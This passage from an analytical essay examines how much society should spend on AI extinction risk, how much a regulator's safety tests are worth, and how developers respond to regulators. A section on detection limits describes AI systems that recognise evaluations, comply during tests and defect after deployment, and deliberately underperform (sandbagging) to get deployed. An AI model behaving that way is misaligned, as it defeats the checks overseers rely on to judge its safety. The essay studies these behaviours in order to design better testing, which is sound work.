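The other reason is diminishing returns. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a combined risk of 1%. Halving one of these probabilities cuts the combined risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point. Once a government has paid for everything that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, the extra spending that longtermists want would add relatively little safety. Citizens may still choose to pay something for the far future.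 If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges for survivors.

### How much should society spend?

Shulman and Thornley test one package. Jones instead looks for the best total amount to spend on reducing AI risk. In his model, a typical person has income y for a period of several years and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. The probability of extinction at the end of the period is δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors enjoy a future worth V, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person chooses x to maximise:

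u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the welfare that consumption brings during the period. Another dollar for safety means a dollar less of consumption, which costs u′(c) in welfare. It also lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and so adds that much to the chance of enjoying the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much welfare as it brings:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

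Economists call this the first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives a more useful version:

x / c = η × δ(x) × v

The ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three factors.

- **η** is the responsiveness of risk to spending: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- **δ(x)** is the size of the risk that remains.
- **v** is the value of a person's remaining life, in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180.

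This is very similar to the rule for the best budget in Parson's review of Posner. As a cautious first guess, Jones sets η at 0.01 and the risk at 1%, which gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

To get a fuller answer, he has to specify how quickly spending reduces the risk:

δ(x) = δ₀ × (1 − φ + φ × e^(−αx))

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Because α is hard to interpret by itself, Jones sets it through ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, the period is ten years, and ξ is one half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

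| Change from the baseline | Jones's optimum, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Period is 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

These are very large sums. Lashkari puts US spending on climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP and US investment in AI at about 1%. Jones compares them to the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he does not claim this was the right amount. Chevalier objects that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, while a country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone else too.

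Since nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random values. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from none to all, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and in 33.1% of the runs it was best to spend nothing. When the maximum risk was raised to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 12.8%. All these results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the shares of runs with no spending do not measure how likely it is that society should spend nothing.

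### When the right amount is zero

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it brings. In Jones's approximation, that happens when:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

T is the length of the period in years, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. Jones values remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and the future is slightly discounted. Removing half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5% × 120 = 0.6 years of GDP. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, which is below one, and the best budget would be zero.

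However, the baseline result fails a simple check in dollars. In slides from August 2025, Jones restates the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person, more than three times as much. The recommended policy also costs more than its benefit, since spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person and lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67% is worth about $33,000.

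The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but safety spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period. This makes the benefit look ten times larger relative to the cost than it is. Neither Chevalier nor Lashkari mentions the problem in their comments.

When the units match, T drops out of the condition, and spending is worthwhile only if ξ × WTP is greater than one. This means a year's GDP must buy more than a year's GDP worth of safety. At Jones's baseline, it buys 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 years' worth. The first dollars are somewhat more effective than average, which raises the figure to about 0.42, still below one. The best budget at that baseline is therefore zero, as it would be in most of his simulation runs.

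Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.4% over the decade. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk, the same percentages Jones reports for risks a tenth as large. Some survey answers are in that range, so the corrected model can still support heavy spending, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than Jones assumed.

The weight on future generations also matters more than Jones suggests when he says that selfish concern for people already alive is enough to justify large budgets. When he includes one future generation the size of today's population, with lives worth twice as much because they are just beginning, the value of survival triples. In matching units, this moves the baseline optimum from zero to about 2.7% of GDP. A government that accepts the 1% risk and the baseline effectiveness would then have to decide how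 much it cares about people who do not yet exist.

The cautious first guess needs the same correction. It justifies spending a total of 1.8% of one year's consumption over the whole period, or about $1,000 a person. For the United States, that is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year for ten years. If risk responds to spending as Jones guesses, the justified amount is still far more than the country spends now. Lashkari puts question marks next to that guess in the slides.

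In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. His smaller figure of $100 billion a year is easier to defend. He suggests it in *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a set of slides for a business audience, and notes that the simple calculation behind it ignores how effective the spending would be. A 1% chance of losing $3.4 quadrillion is an expected loss of $34 trillion, so spending $1 trillion over ten years would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 3% of the risk. The baseline assumptions imply that it would remove about 1%, but they are guesses, and a reader who finds 3% plausible can reasonably support the spending.

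### How much risk AI's benefits could justify

So far AI has appeared only as a danger. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, treats the opposite question of how much extinction risk people should accept in return for what AI might bring. Lashkari's slides set out a compact version. Using AI for T years makes consumption grow at a rate g, but each year carries an extinction risk δ. Society chooses T to maximise the chance of survival times the welfare of survivors:

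e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here e is the mathematical constant and c₀ is consumption today. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to the welfare of survivors and puts δ × u(c) at risk. Society should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about six today, since a life valued at $10 million over forty years comes to $250,000 a year. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% a year, the right-hand side is ten. Society should therefore keep using AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

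How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which describes how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life therefore rises slowly, taking forty years of 10% growth to go from six to ten. An extinction risk of 1% a year over those forty years adds up to a 33% chance of extinction, the figure Jones reports for this case.

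With a curvature of 2, each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before, so people soon have more to lose by dying than to gain by getting richer. The same inputs then give four and a half years of AI and a total risk of 4.4%. With a curvature of 3, the risk is 2.4%. In his August 2025 slides, Jones gives an even lower limit for both cases, 2% or less. His spending model uses a curvature of 2, so using it alongside the 33% figure would be inconsistent.

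Medical progress raises the extinction risk people would accept from AI, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption. Jones finds that even people whose utility function has a curvature of 3 would accept a 25% extinction risk if AI halved mortality. The post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* describes the choice as one between today's path and a gamble on AI, and considers a fall in annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%.

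A rough calculation shows why the acceptable risk is so high. Suppose extra income adds nothing to welfare and people discount the future at 1% a year. If AI cuts annual mortality from 1% to 0.5%, the remaining life they can expect rises from the equivalent of 50 years to about 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50, so they would accept a risk of up to about 25%. This assumes that AI would halve mortality, which no welfare model can establish.

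Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, if safety work cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work. The gains from AI can outweigh the risk only if welfare keeps rising without limit as people get richer, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises both Jones models for assuming that a misaligned AI would harm people without considering its incentives to do so.

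### Why a large loss does not justify a regulator

The funding rule depends on the regulator's effectiveness as well as the expected loss, and none of these authors estimates that effectiveness. Without it, an expected loss of $34 trillion doesn't show that a regulator costing a few hundred million dollars a year is worth funding. Shulman and Thornley's AI spending goes mainly to research. Jones guesses at the effect of spending a whole year's GDP but, as Chevalier points out, doesn't say what body would spend it.

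His formula is little help at the scale of a regulator. It implies that spending $200 million a year for ten years would remove about 0.002% of a 1% risk. That reduction is worth about $760 million, less than half the $2 billion cost. Under the formula, the first $2 billion is only slightly more productive than the next, whatever the money pays for. In practice, the money might pay for the most useful tests anyone could run, or for an office that files developers' reports.

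The calculation should also include the benefits of AI, because a regulator can delay them. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops. An analyst who values each death in a catastrophe at $10 million should value each death from delay at the same amount. As an illustration, if AI would halve an annual mortality rate of 1% in a US population of 340 million, a month's delay would result in about 140,000 deaths, valued at $1.4 trillion. A regulator facing an expected loss of $34 trillion would have to reduce it by more than 4% to offset that delay. A typical review would do much less harm, because it would hold back one company's model while people kept using the others.

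## Measuring what better evaluation is worth

An analyst who tries to guess a regulator's effectiveness, e, as a single number has little to go on. It is easier to estimate in three parts:

e = reach × detection rate × follow-through

Reach is the share of expected harm that comes from dangers a test could reveal. The detection rate is the probability that the regulator's tests reveal one of those dangers when it is present. Follow-through is the chance that a finding leads to action that prevents the harm.

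The high-quality regulator in the earlier example removed 40% of expected harm. For example, this could happen if testing could reach two-thirds of the harm, the tests had an 80% detection rate, and three in four findings led to effective action. These three factors multiply, so if any of them were zero, the regulator would remove no harm. A low value for one factor also limits the benefit of improving the others. With perfect tests, this regulator's effectiveness would rise only from 40% to 50%.

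The formula leaves out deterrence, which needs its own estimate. Each part should also be an average weighted by harm, because the worst dangers may be the hardest to detect.

### Reach and follow-through

A regulator that tests models only before their public release will miss harm from systems that developers use only internally, however good its tests are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes other gaps. Evaluators may not test a relevant ability, or may test the parts of a system separately when the danger comes from combining them. A model that was safe under restricted access may become dangerous when someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

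Sometimes every available version of a test misses part of the danger. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from cybersecurity. To test whether a model can discover new security flaws, an evaluator gives it code that contains one. The model may remember the solution from its training data or find it online instead of discovering the flaw itself. Turning off internet access prevents the online search but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

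Follow-through can be hard to judge even when a developer publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind's safety framework says that the company releases a model only after finding its dangerous capabilities acceptable. The company also published a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case argued that the model was incapable of scheming, or pursuing hidden goals by deception. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the external reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on the release or meant it only as research. DeepMind may well have used it, but an outsider would have no basis for quantifying follow-through.

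Gekker and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Pattern Labs, recommend identifying the decision a test will inform before designing the test. The regulator should know who will receive the result and whether that result alone will settle the decision. Everyone should also agree in advance on the score that counts as dangerous, because an argument about the threshold is much more damaging once the result is in. This advice comes from practitioners and costs very little to follow, though they note that nobody has yet tested it experimentally.

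### What one test is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because someone ran a test before making it. This value depends on both the decision and the test.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of one system. All the figures in this case are illustrative. Releasing the system gains society $5 billion if it is safe and loses $500 billion if it is dangerous. Withholding it yields nothing either way. There is a 2% chance that it is dangerous. Without a test, the expected result of releasing it is:

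0.98 × $5 billion − 0.02 × $500 billion = −$5.1 billion

The regulator should therefore withhold the system, and society gets nothing. Now suppose the regulator can run a test with a 10% false alarm rate, and releases the system only if it passes. The expected result is:

0.98 × 0.9 × $5 billion − 0.02 × (1 − detection rate) × $500 billion

With a 90% detection rate, this comes to about $3.4 billion. The test is worth all of that, since the alternative was zero. With a 60% detection rate, the test is worth only about $0.4 billion. Below about 56%, the result is negative, so the regulator would do better to withhold the system even after a pass. The test is then worth nothing because it cannot change the decision.

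Releasing the system is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 0.99%. A pass on the test with a 60% detection rate lowers that chance from 2% to 0.90%, which is just low enough. A pass on a test with a 50% detection rate lowers it to only 1.1%, which is still too high.

A test that can't reach some dangerous systems has the same effect as a weak test. If the 90% test can reach only 60% of dangerous systems, it catches 54% of all dangerous systems, and a pass no longer justifies release.

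A test can also be worthless because the risk is too low for a failure to change the regulator's decision. If the chance of danger is 0.05%, releasing the system without a test has an expected gain of about $4.7 billion. Because most failures are false alarms, failing the 90% test raises the chance of danger to only about 0.45%, which is below the break-even point of 0.99%. The regulator should therefore release the system even if it fails. A law that automatically blocked every system that failed would cost society an average of about $275 million per system tested.

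| Chance of danger | Best decision without a test | Value of 60% test | Value of 90% test | Gain from upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5% | Release | $1.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 1% | Withhold | $2.5 billion | $4.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2% | Withhold | $0.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 5% | Withhold | $0 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
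| 10% | Withhold | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide when to test a patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that a test makes sense only if its result may change the treatment, and therefore sets two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a patient so likely to have tuberculosis that treatment would remain the better choice even after a negative result. For the 90% test in the release case, the two thresholds are about 0.11% and 8.3%.

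Between those thresholds, the value of each test peaks just below a 1% chance of danger, where releasing and withholding are equally good. According to *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference*, information is generally worth most to people who are indifferent between their options, and less as they come to prefer one more strongly. A study of a possible cure for sickle cell disease, *Cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical cell or gene therapy cure*, found the same pattern. The value of removing all uncertainty was $224,100 per patient when the cure and existing care were equally likely to be the better buy. It fell to $88,900 when the health system was willing to pay more for each year of healthy life, which favoured the cure.

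The last column of the table shows what the upgrade is worth to a ministry that already has the 60% test. The gain is largest, at $3.3 billion, when the chance of danger is 2.2%, because a pass on the 60% test then leaves the regulator exactly undecided.

At a 2% chance of danger, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $100 million if the test is already good enough to change the decision. Each percentage point off the false alarm rate is worth $49 million. Making a test stricter may therefore lose money overall if each extra point of detection adds more than about two points of false alarms.

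The value of a test differs from the value of a regulator, because a regulator can also withhold a system. If developers would otherwise release every system, a regulator with the 90% test improves the expected result by $8.5 billion, of which $5.1 billion comes from the power to withhold and $3.4 billion from the test.

The funding rule gives the same total. The regulator avoids 90% of an expected loss of $10 billion and delays or refuses safe systems worth $490 million. But the rule can make a poor test look useful. By the same method, a regulator with a 50% detection rate gains society $4.5 billion compared with unregulated release. A regulator that withheld the system would gain $5.1 billion and could save the cost of testing. An analyst should therefore compare every testing regime with a ban as well as with no regulation.

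### Why a little testing may be worth nothing

In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, a small amount of information has no marginal value. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. If someone has a few options and clearly prefers one, information that barely changes their beliefs will not change their choice.

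In the release case, the first improvements to a test can be worth nothing. A test that fails 10% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones provides no information. If the chance of danger is 2%, raising the detection rate from 10% to 56% adds no value, and each percentage point above 56% adds $100 million. A ministry that funds half of a good testing programme can therefore get much less than half the benefit.

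Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, list some consequences for buyers of information. They will not want small quantities, and a slight change in price can make them switch from buying none to buying a lot. But the result has exceptions, such as when the options are already tied and even weak evidence can settle the choice.

Weak tests can also be valuable if they sometimes produce conclusive evidence. Suppose a cheap test catches only 5% of dangerous systems but never fails a safe one. At a 0.05% chance of danger, where the 90% test was worth nothing, this one is worth $12.5 million per system. The regulator would have released the system anyway, and the test will occasionally stop a disaster without blocking any safe systems. At a 2% chance of danger, the same test is worthless because the regulator needs reassurance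 before it can release anything, and a pass provides almost none. A test with no false alarms would have to catch more than 51% of dangerous systems to be worth anything at that level of risk.

Whether the first small amount of information has any value also depends on how economists measure information. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies a property of the information that makes the first small amount worthless, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. Whitmeyer instead measures information by how far it moves beliefs on average. By that measure, the first small amount has some value if the decision-maker gets the most useful evidence of any given amount, but it is almost always worthless if they get the least useful.

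Chade and Schlee conclude that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. For a ministry with a small budget, the best response is to choose a few tests that could change a particular decision, because spreading the budget thinly across many tests is much more likely to change no decision at all.

### How detection varies with severity

So far, each test has had one detection rate, but a real set of tests may be good at finding moderate dangers and poor at finding severe ones. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this difference.

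They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and assume evaluators can order their tests along it. The sensitivity, r, of the tests at each level is how readily they detect a system capable of that much danger. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test detects. In the model, tests for dangers beyond a system's true ability always come back negative, so the estimate is never too high.

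Now suppose that a government sets a danger threshold. If sensitivity is constant, the chance that the tests fail to show that a system has crossed it is:

exp(−r × (true level − threshold))

Here exp is the exponential function. The chance of a miss falls as the system moves further past the threshold, because more of the tests apply to it.

The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold of 5. They compare a strong set of tests, with a sensitivity of 2, to a weak set, with a sensitivity of 0.5. In some versions, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money to build harder tests. The lag in the table is how far past the threshold systems get, on average, before a test detects the crossing, excluding cases where no test ever does.

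| Tests (illustrative) | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average lag, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Under 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
| Strong to level 6, then almost none | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak to level 6, then almost none | 41% | 1.3 |

The last row shows a shorter average lag than weak tests throughout, but this is misleading because many of the late detections have become misses, which the average excludes.

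The weak tests do reasonably well if they continue to level 10, but by then the danger is far past the threshold. By level 6, the strong tests have an 86% chance of detecting the crossing, and the weak tests only 39%. In the release case, 39% would be too low to justify releasing a system that passed.

Underinvestment also makes the estimate of danger too low. With constant sensitivity, the average estimate settles at 1/r levels below the truth, which is half a level for the strong tests and two levels for the weak ones. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their formula subtracts the true level from the estimate, so it is negative.)

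The gap becomes much larger where testing stops. When tests are strong up to level 6 and almost absent above it, a system at level 6 gets an average estimate of 5.5. By the formula for these tests, a system at level 10 would get about 6.4, so the estimate rises by less than one level when the true danger rises by four. A ministry that saw only the estimates might conclude that progress had slowed and cut the testing budget further.

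Bova and colleagues think competition could produce this pattern. In their simulation, developers pay for good tests at first, then spend less as the rewards for a quick release grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, which may persuade people that they understand the danger. Systems then become more capable than the tests can measure. Just past the threshold, the bias grows quickly and the chance of detecting that a system has crossed it becomes very low.

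They recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators build only tests near the current level, they will base next year's tests on this year's underestimate, and the error will build up. Testing only at a distant threshold will not show them when systems are approaching it. Starting late costs more, because evaluators have to build the tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

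A ministry cannot take a detection rate from the model, because Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration. They also say that its stronger assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They found it difficult to infer sensitivities from published evaluations by two research organisations, METR and Apollo Research. The model is still a good reason to ask for detection rates at several levels of severity. Most of the loss in a catastrophe calculation comes from the most severe dangers, so an average that includes many easy tests will exaggerate e.

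### What limits detection

Evaluators can only count abilities they get a model to show. This work, called elicitation, includes finding the right instructions, tools and amount of computing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the science of evaluating advanced systems is still nascent and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. In one example it gives, researchers discovered only after a system's release that it consistently explained how to build bombs if users asked in Morse code.

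Limited effort makes this worse. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, it expected to underestimate the model's abilities because it had little time to improve the software that lets the model act as an agent. The AI Security Institute's finding about computing limits also suggests that limited testing can miss abilities. An evaluator can prove that a model is dangerous by getting it to do something dangerous once, but failing to do so may only mean that the evaluator did not try hard enough. Regulators may also struggle to learn from one another, since methods that draw out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

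Better elicitation helps little if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models are increasingly likely to identify certain tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would on similar tasks in ordinary use. This matters most for tests of what a model tends to do.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a system that may be misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with the evaluator's. The evaluator tests one copy of the system and sees whether it complies or defects. In one example, both sides get a payoff of 0 if the evaluator does not deploy the system. If the evaluator deploys it, the system gets 1 by taking the action it prefers, which may be harmful.

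With these payoffs, the value of testing depends heavily on whether a misaligned system can recognise the test. Suppose the evaluator deploys any system that complies. A misaligned system that recognises tests will comply during them and defect afterwards, so no number of tests will detect it. If it cannot tell testing from deployment, it has to follow the same strategy in both. If it defects with probability q each time, the chance that it passes one test and then defects in deployment is q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%. With ten such tests, the maximum falls to about 3.5%. A regulator with money for more tests should therefore first consider making the existing ones more realistic.

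A related problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. A model that does this in a test of dangerous abilities may look safe enough to release. Bova and colleagues report that Apollo Research observed sandbagging in 2024, in tests where models had been given a goal and schemed to pursue it. Such experiments show that some models can underperform strategically, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

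Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, examines the motive. In his model, a system can score anything up to its true ability, and underperforming has a small cost that grows with the size of the shortfall. The system values being deployed later. With some probability, the score becomes known to those who decide on deployment, and a higher score makes deployment less likely. The system then chooses a score that falls short of its ability by:

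value of future deployment × probability that the score is used × effect of each point on the chance of deployment

The more a test score decides deployment, the stronger the system's incentive to underperform. For illustration, suppose that future deployment is worth 40 after discounting for delay, that each point on the test lowers the chance of deployment by five percentage points, and that the system's true ability is 10. On the same test, the system scores 10 if the score is never used to decide deployment, 9 if it is used half the time, and 8 if it is always used.

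This result is mathematical and assumes that the system wants to be deployed and understands how the regulator will use its score. In the model, all systems able enough to score above zero underperform by the same amount, so a regulator that knew the amount could add it back to their scores and still use the test. In practice, the regulator would not know how much a system valued deployment, or whether it valued deployment at all.

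If Tian's assumptions hold, the parts of effectiveness are not independent, because better follow-through can reduce the detection rate. Suppose, again for illustration, that the detection rate is 90% when the regulator never acts on its findings and falls steadily to 30% when it always does. Acting on every finding would stop 30% of the danger within reach. Acting on three-quarters of them would raise the detection rate to 45% and stop 34% of that danger. Ignoring every finding would remove the motive to underperform but make the tests useless. A regulator could instead base part of its decision on evidence that the system cannot easily control, such as training records or reports of past incidents.

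## Predicting how developers respond to regulatory quality

The estimate of effectiveness still lacks deterrence, the share of expected harm that disappears because developers expect the regulator to catch them and take more care. An analyst can add it as follows:

e = deterrence + (1 − deterrence) × share of the remaining harm that the regulator stops

Suppose deterrence reduces expected harm by 20%, and the high-quality regulator in the earlier example stops 40% of the remaining harm. The regulator's effectiveness is then 52%, and break-even harm falls from $750 million to $577 million a year if costs stay the same. Deterrence can also be negative. If developers relied on the regulator and took less care, raising expected harm by 10%, effectiveness would fall to 34% and break-even harm would rise to $882 million a year.

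Data on how AI developers respond to regulators are scarce, so most work on the question uses game theory. The games show what deterrence depends on, but we can't use them to estimate how strong it would be.

### A race without a regulator

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize. A developer can take safety precautions, or skip them and work s times as fast. If it skips them throughout, it has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything. Bova and colleagues based their 2023 model of regulators on this race.

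The table gives one developer's average payoff per unit of time, where 1 is the value of the prize in a race between careful developers. It leaves out the cost of precautions and the revenue developers earn during the race, both small compared with the prize.

| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Skips safety | (1 − p_r) × s | (1 − p_r) × s / 2 |

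Both papers measure society's welfare by adding up the developers' payoffs. Two careful developers get 1/2 each, and two careless ones get (1 − p_r) × s / 2 each. Society therefore prefers care when:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

Developers in the model learn by copying whoever is doing better. In the long run, most of them settle on the choice that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be careful or careless. Adding up each row of the table, care earns 1/2 and skipping safety earns (1 − p_r) × 3s/2. Developers therefore choose care without a regulator only when:

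p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers skip safety and society gains from their speed. Above 78%, developers are careful because of the danger to themselves. The dilemma zone is between the two thresholds, where society would gain if developers were careful but competition leads them to skip safety.

The 2023 preprint reverses the inequalities for these thresholds. Bova and colleagues use p for the probability of avoiding a disaster, and write that developers choose care when p is greater than 1/(3s). That would mean developers take more care as the danger falls. Their payoffs and figures support the thresholds given here, as does the 2019 paper. Their payoff table also omits s where a careless developer meets a careful one, which would lower the 78% threshold to 71%. Both errors remain in the 2024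 journal version.

More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. Han and colleagues explain that a bigger group is more likely to include at least one developer who skips safety and wins. By the same method, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94% in a race between five developers, while society's threshold stays at 33%.

These results apply when the prize is close and much larger than the revenue from products along the way. When the prize is remote, Han and colleagues find that most developers are careful anyway. When the risk is low, they can even be too careful, and society would gain if they moved faster.

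### How good the regulator has to be

In the 2023 model, regulators choose their quality, and developers see it before deciding whether to be careful. A high-quality regulator that catches a careless developer makes it slow down. In the main examples, the slowed developer works at half the speed of a careful one, so it has a one-in-three chance of beating a careful rival.

The following thresholds come from the model's payoffs with the missing s restored. Each is the level of risk above which developers choose care.

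| Detection rate | Skipping safety is 1.5 times as fast | Skipping safety is 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78% | 92% |
| 30% | 65% | 87% |
| 60% | 35% | 76% |
| 80% | Careful at any risk | 50% |
| Society's threshold | 33% | 75% |

Bova and colleagues report that a detection rate of around 0.6 fits society's preferences best. Given the payoffs, the exact match is 61%, regardless of how much faster it is to skip safety. A higher rate causes the excessive caution described earlier, which is one form of over-regulation.

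The best detection rate also depends on the penalty. If the regulator could ban a careless developer from the race, a 45% rate would be enough. If it could only slow the developer to the speed of a careful rival, it would need a 73% rate. Stronger legal powers may therefore deter developers more cheaply than better tests would. But Bova and colleagues doubt that governments can ban powerful companies from markets where they are established, noting that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action.

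A ministry should not adopt 60% as a target. The figure depends on a welfare measure that counts only the developers, and it changes a great deal when outsiders can be hurt.

### How to pay regulators

The regulators in this model are private firms licensed by the government, and every developer has to use one. Good testing costs more than it earns, so before any government payment, a high-quality regulator makes a profit of −1 and a low-quality one makes 0. The government can't tell them apart in advance, and paying both the same amount would leave the low-quality firm better off.

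Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch doesn't keep them investing in better tests, because developers can see how good their regulator is. Once a regulator invests, its developers become careful, and it has nobody left to catch and no bounty to cover the cost of the tests. It then stops investing, and the developers go back to skipping safety. In the simulations, no regulator invests in the long run. According to the journal version by Bova and colleagues, larger bounties don't help either, and mixing bounties with better incentives weakens those incentives.

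Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator and taking the money back if the government discovers an unsafe developer that the regulator missed. They call these payments vigilant incentives. When developers are careful only under a high-quality regulator, investing in quality is profitable if:

payment > (r_low − r_high) / (1 − p_low²)

Here r_low and r_high are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before the payment, and p_low is the low-quality regulator's detection rate. The rate is squared because each race has two developers, and a regulator keeps the payment only if it catches both. If p_low is zero, the payment must exceed 1. If p_low is 50%, it must exceed 1.33, because a low-quality regulator then keeps the payment a quarter of the time.

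Some regulators become complacent even under vigilant incentives. If developers stay careful whatever the regulator does, a lazy regulator receives the same payment as a diligent one and saves the cost of testing. Some developers respond to this complacency by skipping safety precautions again.

Regulators also give up on high quality where they can't deter anyone. The simulations use a payment of 1.2 and a detection rate of 60%. If both developers skip safety regardless, a high-quality regulator catches both only 36% of the time and loses 0.57 on average. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to make high quality worthwhile. Bova and colleagues consider a low payment useful because it discourages testing where society would rather developers took risks, but it also leaves some unsafe developers in the dilemma zone.

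A more serious problem is that the government has to find out what private regulators missed. For everyday failures, it can wait for complaints and incident reports. But a catastrophe may be the first proof that a regulator missed a danger, and taking back a payment at that point would achieve very little. The government could instead retest a random sample of the systems private regulators have approved, but it would then need much of the expensive testing capacity it hoped to leave to the market.

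### Should the government regulate directly?

Bova and colleagues also model a government regulator that always tests to the same high standard. At a 60% detection rate, it makes every developer in the dilemma zone careful, which the private regulators do not achieve. But it also keeps catching developers outside the zone.

Suppose that skipping safety makes development four times as fast and the risk of disaster is 10%. In the model's units, two careless developers together earn 3.6, compared with 1 for two careful ones. A 60% detection rate is too low to deter them from skipping safety, and the regulator catches both in 36% of races, which lowers their combined payoff to 2.3. This is another form of over-regulation, because the regulator punishes developers for taking risks that raise social welfare as the model measures it.

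Bova and colleagues conclude that private regulators strike a better balance when nobody knows the level of risk. However, they assume the government regulator cannot choose when to test. A real agency could test fewer systems if it found little danger, which would make the comparison closer. They also describe public and private regulation as complements, because private regulators need a capable government to check their work.

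In their illustration involving large language models, risk averages 50% and skipping safety makes development four times as fast on average. Society's threshold at that speed is 75%, so they expect regulation in this case to bring mainly over-regulation. That conclusion holds only if a disaster hurts nobody but the developers.

### Adding harm to outsiders

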